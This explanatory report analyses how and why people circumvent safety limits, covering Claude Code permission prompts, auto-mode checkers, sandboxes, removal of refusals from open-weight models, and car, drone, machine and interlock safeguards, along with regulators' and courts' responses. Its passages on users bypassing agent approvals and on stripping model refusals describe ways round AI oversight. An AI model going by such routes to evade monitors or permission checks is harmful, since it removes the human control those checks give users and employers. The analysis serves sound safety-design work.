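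Age is a little easier to check. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a brief summary, reports that from 8 July Anthropic would ask for photo identification and a selfie when it suspected abuse or under-age use. Business customers and users of the API, the interface through which other programs send requests, were exempt. A teenager using an app built on the API would therefore face such a check only if the app's developer had one too.

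There is much less public evidence about how minors get round age limits than about how companies get round regional ones. Minors could obviously borrow an adult's account, much as parents have ordered Waymo rides for their children. A document check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later.

These checks can also harm honest adults. The user who had written to Claude in English eventually lost the account because Anthropic's system judged them to be under 18. The user complained that a ban for being Chinese would at least have made sense. Identity checks also require people to trust the company that performs them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that Discord dropped a planned partnership with Persona, the verifier Anthropic chose, after researchers found that Persona had compared users' biometric data with government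 watchlists.

### Subscriptions in unapproved programs

AI companies also limit which programs may use a subscription. Anthropic charges subscribers a flat monthly fee, while its API customers pay by the amount of text they process. In early 2026, some subscribers connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) says that people who paid $20 to $200 a month were using computing worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than that. These subscribers had genuine, paid accounts, but Anthropic had not priced the subscriptions for use with OpenClaw.

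The rules then changed several times. In February, Google restricted Gemini subscribers who did the same thing, without warning them, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Anthropic rewrote its consumer terms that month and cut off outside agents on 4 April, though their users could still pay for what they used. In May, it announced a separate monthly credit for such programs, but it paused that plan on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that, for now, use through third-party apps still draws on the subscription.

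Yet Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products or routing requests through a customer's subscription. A subscriber who read both pages could reasonably be unsure whether connecting an outside agent was allowed, so it is hard to call doing so circumvention.

Anthropic said it set the limit because of cost. Its own programs reuse text that the servers have already processed, and outside agents often did not. The choice of program can still affect safety, because the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent are part of that program. Someone who switches to another agent gets whatever safeguards its developer has built.

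### How a permission prompt works

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the model cannot access files by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, such as one that edits a document or runs a command, and the program on the user's computer first checks the request against a list of rules. The program lets the agent read and search files without the user's approval, because these actions change nothing, and the user can add rules that approve other actions in advance. If no rule covers a request, the program pauses and shows it to the user, who can approve it once, approve it and turn off similar prompts, or refuse. If the user approves, the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next step.

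Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes settings that required approval for every file change and command, so a long task could produce dozens of prompts. The user approves each one with a keypress, which is a proxy for having read and understood the command. Someone who approves without reading satisfies the prompt in much the same way as the drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel.

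A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent's actions cannot affect the rest of the computer, and it works whether or not the user is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious. The user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who want a more useful agent therefore have more reasons to open the sandbox.

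Lists of allowed tools can also permit more than they appear to. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program permits almost everything, since such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule for commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were about as broad in practice, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. Most of these people were probably trying to avoid interruptions, and may not have realised how much they had permitted.

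Spending limits are simpler, because the company's server can count what an account uses. Under the credit plan that Anthropic paused, an outside agent would have stopped when the month's credit ran out, unless the customer had switched on extra billing. Customers can legitimately raise their own caps, but an employee who moves an agent to another account to escape an employer's cap is circumventing it.

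### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

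Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be partly right, but more interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, so experience may explain less of the rise in automatic approval.

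The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the API. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, and 67% on the most complex, as having some form of human involvement. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in the tasks that would be hardest to check afterwards. One reason may be that approving each step becomes unmanageable as the steps multiply.

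When Claude Code does show a permission prompt, users nearly always accept: an early Anthropic figure was 93%, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so these rates alone do not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

In an experiment on whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

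The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, who would have had more to lose. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might also have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers' 13.6%, they would miss most of them. The decline over a session resembles what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

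### Automatic approval and the employer's policy

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans in August. In this mode, a second AI model checks each risky action in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

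In the testers' study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test, which used 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what an employee wanted, the checker missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

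A user who turns on auto mode is choosing an option the maker offers, not circumventing a limit. The same is true of the broader setting that skips every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. A quarter of interactive sessions start with that setting on. This is strong evidence that people dislike prompts, but it does not measure rule-breaking. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox where the agent could do little damage.

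Bypassing a limit counts as circumvention when someone else has the authority to set it. Employers can fix a default mode for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated the approval prompts, but skipping them entirely was too dangerous for the company to allow. An engineer there who skipped them anyway would have circumvented a limit on unsupervised use, even though Anthropic provided the setting. So would an employee who did the company's work through a personal account to avoid its controls.

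How often this happens is unknown. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is a customer story in a product announcement and gives no numbers, but it suggests that some employers allow automatic approval because it gives staff who find the prompts intolerable an option that still includes a check.

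### Open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker has only the licence and the refusals it trained into the model to rely on.

Meta's Llama 4 licence grants no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that others build with the model. Nothing in the downloaded files checks where the user is. Meta also prohibits military use of its models. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for possible military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not switch the model off. Licences probably restrain large companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, much better than they restrain anonymous individuals.

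A model's refusals are part of its parameters, which anyone who has a copy of the model can alter. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can remove most refusals and leave the model about as capable as before. Users of a model on a company's server can sometimes get round its refusals by rephrasing a request, which is called jailbreaking, but someone who has removed the refusals doesn't need to. A later section covers training methods that resist such changes.

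Distillation connects this problem with the regional limits. Anthropic argues that a model trained on illicitly obtained outputs is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if its developer then releases it openly. The announcement gives no test results for this, and the developer could train the new model to refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic would have no say in whether the developer did so, and anyone who downloaded the model could remove those refusals.

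## Why do users defeat limits, and how often does it happen?

Defeating a limit takes effort and can bring a penalty, so most people who do it presumably expect to gain something. The gain varies by case, as does the quality of the evidence about it.

### What users stand to gain

Irritation is one motive, as drivers' complaints about "nags" suggest, but it is probably not widespread, since most of the owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed thought the safeguards helpful. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes another survey, of more than 1,000 drivers, in which people preferred systems with appropriate safeguards. But the typical driver's opinion is a poor guide to the motives of the few who buy wheel weights. Irritation also depends on how many interruptions are needless. Most of Claude Code's permission prompts concern routine commands, which helps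 explain why many users switch them off.

Lost time matters most to people at work. A drone pilot with FAA approval could wait hours or days for DJI to unlock the aircraft, and in German factories, as described below, time is the main reason people give for bypassing safeguards. Drivers who fool an attention monitor usually want to free up time for other things. Buyers of the doll heads, for example, wanted to eat, sleep or look at their phones.

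Owners who unlocked FSD resented having paid for a feature they could not use. Electrek also blames the repeated postponement of European approval, writing that owners had been "burned so many times by missed deadlines" that many bought unlocking modules instead of waiting. Delay may well add to the resentment, because a ban that is always about to end looks like a formality. But Electrek's explanation is a journalist's interpretation, and nobody has surveyed the owners. One way to test it would be to check whether demand for the modules falls in each country that approves FSD. Approval would not discourage drivers who cheat the attention monitor.

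Users who are confident that the system needs no supervision see less danger in cheating, so they are more likely to act on their other motives. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), regular users of partial automation said they were more likely to eat or text with it on than without it. Many of them had presumably driven for months without a crash.

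A few people defeat limits to gain an audience. One possible case is the Tesla promoter whose videos showed no attention prompts. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, regularly shared the videos as evidence of how well FSD performed. If a device did suppress the prompts, Musk was publicising the result, whether or not he knew about it. This motive is easy to overrate, though, because people who want attention publish the evidence while most others hide it.

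### Bypassed guards in German factories

Industrial machines often have a switch that stops them when someone opens a door or cover. The switch detects the door's position indirectly, and workers can make it register a closed door when the door is open. German accident insurers have twice tried to find out how often workers do this.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, used two questionnaires, mainly in metalworking. The first had 940 respondents, about 65% of whom were safety inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed almost 37% of guards, permanently or some of the time. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third. An English press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, gives the result as "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial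 machines. This overstates the finding, because the 37% was an average of people's estimates and referred to guards.

Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire for 202 machines with bypassed guards, most of which they found on routine visits. Because the sample contains only tampered machines, it can't show how often people bypass guards, but it helps explain why they do.

In the first questionnaire, 43% of the reasons given were about time, such as faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Operators of the 202 machines also wanted to see what the tool was doing, and guards often made that difficult. For roughly 30% to 40% of the machines tampered with for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job without tampering. Bypassing a guard took 12 minutes on average. Employers tolerated it in almost 60% of cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's service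 staff had shown how to do it.

Inspectors rated the risk from the tampering at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that when nothing goes wrong for long enough, operators conclude that nothing will. Drivers and users of AI agents could easily reach the same conclusion, since most trips they don't supervise and most commands they don't read also end well. Only 3% of the operators saw tampering as a sporting challenge.

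There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines. Tampering did not necessarily cause all of them, and there was no comparison group of machines with working guards.

DGUV's update, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, reports an online survey that 839 people, mostly safety specialists, answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people bypassed guards temporarily on 17.2% of machines and permanently on another 10%, for a total of 27.2%. This total is not comparable with the earlier 37%, because the new survey asked about machines instead of guards, covered all industries, and recruited people partly through social media. However, 57% of respondents thought tampering had become less common over the previous decade.

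About a quarter of respondents (25.7%) knew of an accident caused by tampering in a company they worked for or advised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item about the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to tampering. The survey can't be the source of that number, because it recorded only whether such an accident had ever happened, and the insurers' accident statistics don't identify tampering.

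The survey also compared companies by whether a supervisor had known about tampering and tolerated it:

| Measure | Tolerated at least once | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with guards bypassed, temporarily or permanently | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with guards bypassed permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by tampering | 36.8% | 17.9% |

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) reports a statistically significant link between tampering and supervisors' tolerance of it, and sensibly recommends working with managers. But tolerance may not be the whole cause. Supervisors may be more willing to tolerate tampering when a machine is nearly unusable with its guard in place, and a respondent who knows about one kind of problem is more likely to know about others.

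These findings are most relevant to AI agents at work, where an employer may forbid staff to skip permission prompts but reward them for finishing quickly. The percentages do not apply to other systems. A machine guard can prevent someone from doing a paid job, whereas an attention monitor mostly interrupts drivers who would rather be doing something else. Where a safeguard does obstruct legitimate work, designers can check in advance whether users will have a motive to defeat it, using the procedure in a later section.

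### Diesel pickups without emissions controls

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used sales records, rather than opinions, to count diesel pickups whose owners had removed the hardware that cleans the exhaust. Removing it almost always requires altering the engine's software as well, and sellers typically tie each copy of the new software to one vehicle. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) therefore counts each copy sold as one altered truck. Using records from 26 companies, gathered over about five years of investigations, the agency confirmed that 352,109 large pickups were altered between 2009 and 2019.

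For some products, EPA had records only from distributors. It assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many other sellers it could find, and scaled the figures up. This raised the total to 557,478, about 15% of the 3.8 million comparable diesel trucks registered in 2016. More than a third of that total depends on rough assumptions about market share. On a later web page, EPA attributes the resulting pollution to "known sales", which overstates how much the agency knew.

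The true number could also be higher, because EPA had no sales data for 12 product lines and did not count trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. The agency says the report is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally.

EPA says that some owners want to avoid spending money and time on maintaining the controls, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. It doesn't say how common each motive is. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners altered them, so worn-out parts are probably not the main reason.

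The modules that unlock FSD are a close parallel. Owners buy them, have plenty of time to install them, and benefit every time they use the feature. Investigators with access to the sellers' records could count them in much the same way, although one module might move between cars. The method would work badly for doll heads and wheel weights, which fit any car and may rarely be used. The risk also falls on different people, because an altered truck pollutes the air for everyone nearby, while a driver who fools an attention monitor could die in the resulting crash, which ought to discourage some people.

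### Alcohol ignition interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and the driver must take further tests during the drive. US states require the device for many people caught driving drunk. Like an attention monitor, it checks the driver on every trip and keeps a log.

The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Evaluation of the Washington State Ignition Interlock Pilot Program 2009* (2014) used the logs of 11,202 drivers and found that 21% had tampered with the interlock or tried to get around it at least once, for example by having someone else blow into it. These drivers made an average of 11.6 attempts each.

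Avoiding the device altogether was more common. Of the Washington drivers who were required to have an interlock in 2009, 56% had one installed. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit for the state legislature, reports a rate of 41% among the 65,782 drivers who became subject to the requirement between January 2018 and June 2025. Cost is probably one reason. The device costs about $2,700 a year, and the installation rate was 30% among the lowest earners and 74% among the highest.

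Some of the drivers without an interlock were breaking no rule, because they had stopped driving. In 2025, the State Patrol contacted 2,039 of them in one county, and 89% of those who responded said they were not driving, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Despite state law, most people ordered to use ignition interlock device don’t*. However, they had an obvious reason to tell the police that. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) cites research in which up to 80% of offenders with suspended licences drove anyway.

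Voas considers tampering a smaller problem than switching cars. In a sample from New Mexico, 76% of interlock users rearrested for drunk driving were in a car without the device. That share is high partly because a drunk driver has trouble starting a car that has an interlock. Interlocks reduce repeat offences by about 64% while they are installed, according to two reviews that Voas cites. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if a fifth of its users try to defeat it.

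Users of autonomous systems can also switch, from a geofenced drone to one without a geofence, or from a hosted AI model to an open-weight one. But the 21% is a poor guide to how many would cheat. Interlock users have a record of drunk driving, and many have the device only because a court or licensing authority required it. Most Tesla owners chose their cars and have no such record.

### Why there is no good count for cars, drones or agents

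People who circumvent a limit have good reason to hide it. Few drivers told Mueller and colleagues that they had acted to stop the reminders, but others may have done so without admitting it. Logs can also miss circumvention, because when a decoy works, the log shows the driver as attentive.

The makers also keep most of the logs private. Tesla, for example, has not published how many unlocking modules it has detected. Public authorities don't always publish these figures either. Maryland requires interlocks to record every bypass attempt and to photograph whoever gives the breath sample. Maryland MVA's *Ignition Interlock Report FY 2024* (2025) gives the number of participants (12,530) and the number removed for breaking the rules (1,814), but not the number of bypass attempts.

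The true number of cases is therefore at least as high as the number confirmed. The South Korean counts are minimums for the places and periods they cover, and the much larger count for China has no known source. A rise in confirmed cases may only reflect closer investigation.

Some unconfirmed tampering alerts come from honest users. *Acceptability and Feasibility of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a systematic review, describes two studies of ankle monitors that detect alcohol through the skin. Tampering occurred on about 2% of monitored days, but only around half of those days coincided with drinking. On the other days, wearers had inadvertently disturbed the sensor because it was uncomfortable.

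Independent measurement avoids some of these problems. The rooftop receiver in Tampa, for example, did not depend on DJI's logs or on what pilots reported. Nothing similar exists for cars, because a roadside observer cannot tell whether the face a cabin camera detects is real. An AI company can observe its own servers, but not what happens on a customer's computer or in a downloaded model.

### The share of users and the share of use

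The 2% figure for ankle monitors is a share of days, whereas the 21% for interlocks is a share of people, and the two kinds of figure can differ greatly. Washington's interlock users each tried to start their cars about 98 times a month and kept the device for about a year, on average. That works out to nearly 14 million attempted starts, compared with about 27,000 attempts at tampering. One in five drivers tampered, but there was about one tampering attempt for every 500 attempted starts.

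The 21% figure makes the interlock sound much less reliable than it was, but even 0.2% could be serious if most of the attempts came when people were drunk. A minority of users can also do a lot of harm. The EPA estimates that the altered diesel trucks, 15% of the comparable fleet, emit as much extra nitrogen oxide as more than nine million additional compliant trucks would.

Out-of-scope use can also be much more common than circumvention. A count of cheating devices would leave out the 18% of Tampa flights that went above the usual legal height limit but stayed under DJI's own cap. It would also leave out the drivers in the IIHS studies who did other things while satisfying the attention monitor.

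To estimate the danger, a carmaker would need to know how many drivers had fooled the monitor, how far they had driven while doing so, and how often they were looking away. It could get a partial count of the drivers from confirmed detections. The other two are much harder to establish because the driver has fooled the monitor that would normally record whether they were watching the road.

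## What do regulators and courts expect of the maker?

When a driver fools an attention monitor and then hits someone, the blame could fall on the driver, the seller of the cheating device, or the carmaker whose monitor didn't detect the device. US law treats the three differently and is clearest about the seller.

### Sellers and owners

NHTSA regulates motor vehicle equipment as well as vehicles. In enforcement guidance, NHTSA (2016) explained that equipment includes replacement parts, accessories and additions bought after the car. It also includes software, such as aftermarket updates and, in some circumstances, programs on outside devices that connect to the car. Makers of these products must report safety defects, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The agency cited its authority over equipment as the basis for its 2018 letter about the Autopilot Buddy.

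A garage that disabled an attention monitor in a Level 2 car would probably not break another US law on safety devices. The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a safety device, but it covers only devices installed to comply with a federal safety standard. No such standard requires an attention monitor in a Level 2 car. NHTSA did not cite this law in the announcement about the Autopilot Buddy.

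The law also leaves out car owners. In a 2002 letter to a company that adapted vehicles for disabled people, NHTSA wrote that the ban covers businesses that customise cars, even on the owner's instructions, but not individuals who modify their own vehicles. Drivers usually fit wheel weights and doll heads themselves, so the ban would not apply to them even if it covered attention monitors. NHTSA advised owners to check state law, which can be stricter. South Korea, by contrast, has pursued owners who unlocked FSD.

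Ordinary traffic law still applies to an owner who circumvents a system's limits. In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk driver who had used a device to fool his car's hands-on-wheel check and moved to the passenger seat while the driver-assistance system drove. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving, holding that the person who switches on a driver-assistance system remains the driver. The SAE standard assigns the roles in the same way. The court did not decide whether the carmaker should have built a better check.

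### What a maker has to foresee

The US rule on misuse comes from *United States v. General Motors* (1975), often called the *Wheels* case, in which GM blamed wheel failures on owners who had overloaded their pickups. The appeals court held that a vehicle can be defective if it fails often enough in normal operation, which includes "ordinary abuse", meaning abuse by owners that the maker could reasonably foresee. The court said the law protects the owner "who is lackadaisical" as well as the careful one. The number of failures must be more than trivial, but they need not affect a large share of the vehicles.

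NHTSA applied this reasoning to automation in its non-binding 2016 guidance. Its example was a gear selector that gives the driver no physical cue about which gear is engaged. Some drivers will predictably get out believing the car is in park, so the maker should add an effective warning or immobilise the car when the door opens. Similarly, a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not account for a distracted driver having to take over. NHTSA also said that if the cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even before anything fails, so the agency would not have to wait for crashes.

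It is less clear whether "ordinary abuse" includes deliberate cheating. A driver who puts a plastic head in front of a camera is doing more than being careless, and the owners in *Wheels* had not set out to defeat a safeguard. But shops sell these products openly and owners post videos of them, so a carmaker could hardly call the practice unforeseeable. The answer may depend on how easy the cheating is. If a water bottle strapped to the wheel can fool the monitor, the maker can find and fix that design weakness, but even a good monitor might fail against someone who rewrites the car's software.

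### The Autopilot recall

The most important US example of these principles is Tesla's recall of 12 December 2023, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. It excludes about half from further analysis, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the impact. In another 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.

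NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and concluded that Autopilot encouraged more confidence, because it was easy to switch on and exercised more control over the car. The agency found the attention monitor too weak for a system that encouraged that much confidence, though not necessarily for every car. It said this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". A maker could respond to such a finding by strengthening the monitor or by letting the system do less.

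Tesla mostly chose to strengthen the monitor and the warnings. It acknowledged in its defect report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and delivered a five-part remedy, which NHTSA describes in a letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that they have switched off the steering | An optional setting in which turning the wheel also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
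| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

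In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of the steering. These crashes prove that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but it is impossible to tell without mileage whether the crash rate fell. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would make it possible to compare the rates. It also asked for the date of every strike and suspension, by vehicle, but Tesla has not published those records.

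NHTSA was also concerned about the design of the remedy. Owners of existing cars had to find the new steering setting in a menu and turn it on, and the agency's testers could change it while driving. An opt-in safeguard will do little for drivers who don't want it. The testers also obscured the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The test was preliminary, and Tesla has since tightened its camera monitoring, but the result suggests that the recall at first did little about one of the simplest ways to defeat the camera.

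By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls of physical parts could match that rate, but it measures only how many cars received the remedy. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its query into the remedy. In March 2026, it also upgraded an investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a stage that typically comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

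### Keeping a system on its own roads

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot issue binding rules. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, it recommended a stronger measure than better warnings: carmakers should build in safeguards that restrict automated control to the conditions it was designed for. In later comments to NHTSA, the NTSB drew on four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019, three of them fatal, and treated the design domain and driver engagement as separate safety issues. The distinction is useful because a car whose automation cannot be engaged on an unsuitable road does not need to detect whether the driver is alert there.

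The 2023 recall made Autopilot stricter about driver attention near traffic controls off the highway, but still let drivers use it there.

A jury considered the consequences of that design choice in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and should not have let drivers use it on a road like this one.

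In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Most of the award against Tesla is therefore punitive, even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

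The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber and three other industry groups argued in a July brief that the verdict would create a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Limiting a system to particular highways was indeed not standard, since only Super Cruise did so in IIHS's 2020 count. But Super Cruise also shows that such a limit was feasible, and an industry's usual practice can be too lax.

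The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that, if the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

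Tesla has settled several other cases before trial. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, but the settlement meant that no jury decided it. What a maker tells customers can add to its liability, because it is harder to blame drivers for trusting a system too much if the maker encouraged that trust.

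### The makers' reply

CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blames the Key Largo crash on driver error, not a design defect. Tesla also argues that the driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Its broader position, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, is that carmakers can't be held responsible for reckless drivers. DJI made much the same argument when it withdrew its no-fly zones.

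This argument is stronger when the user has deliberately disabled a safeguard. McGee was careless, but he had not fitted a device to defeat his car's driver monitoring. Someone who fits one knows about the limit, has usually read a warning, and puts money or effort into getting round it. Making the manufacturer pay for every such case could also lead it to build monitors so strict that they penalise honest drivers, or to withdraw a useful feature.

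People injured by a cheating driver never accepted the risk. The driver may be unable to compensate them, and a small overseas seller of doll heads may be impossible to sue. The maker is often the only party that can fix the weakness in every car at once. The verdict in *Benavides* shows that a jury can hold a maker partly responsible without excusing the driver.

What the maker knew should also matter. Tesla's software reportedly detects some defeat devices, so the company can't plausibly say it did not expect drivers to use them. But a maker that looks for cheating collects evidence that a plaintiff could later use against it. Courts could reduce this problem by giving makers credit for acting on what they find.

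### Approval before sale

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually intervenes after something has gone wrong. Under UN Regulation No 171, a maker must satisfy an approval authority before selling a Level 2 system. The rule also covers tampering, so the maker shares responsibility for preventing it. The maker must document its safeguards, but if it had taken reasonable precautions, it could still comply even if some owners later found a way round them.

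In September 2025, China's industry ministry published draft mandatory safety requirements for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. The draft would require makers to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and not only check for force on the wheel. Under the guiding case on the drunk driver, a driver who cheats the system remains responsible.

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" most explicitly, as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of such misuse and take measures against them. These duties pass to any company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

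Those provisions matter more for AI agents than for cars, because the Act leaves most vehicle requirements to the EU's separate approval rules. They cover only some agents. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk, but a coding assistant is not high-risk merely because its user can skip the permission prompts.

### What safety ratings reward

Ratings put pressure on makers without imposing a legal duty. Since 2020, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has graded assisted driving in a way that addresses the mismatch NHTSA found in Autopilot. Its original scheme scored how much help the car gave and how well it kept the driver engaged, and counted only the lower score towards the total. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so only the 36 counted towards its total. Euro NCAP's protocols for 2026 also reward driver monitoring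 in the main star rating.

IIHS tests safeguards in more detail. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine brands. IIHS rated none of them good, one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. The table gives the requirements in four of the five areas tested.

| Area | What the system should do | Systems that met every requirement |
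|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notice a covered camera, a hidden face, a downward gaze, hands off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, hands holding a phone-sized block | None |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out for the rest of the trip | 1 |
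| Safety features | Refuse to run unless the seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention are on | 3 |

The fifth area, driver involvement, covers matters such as whether the driver has to confirm a lane change, and more systems did well there.

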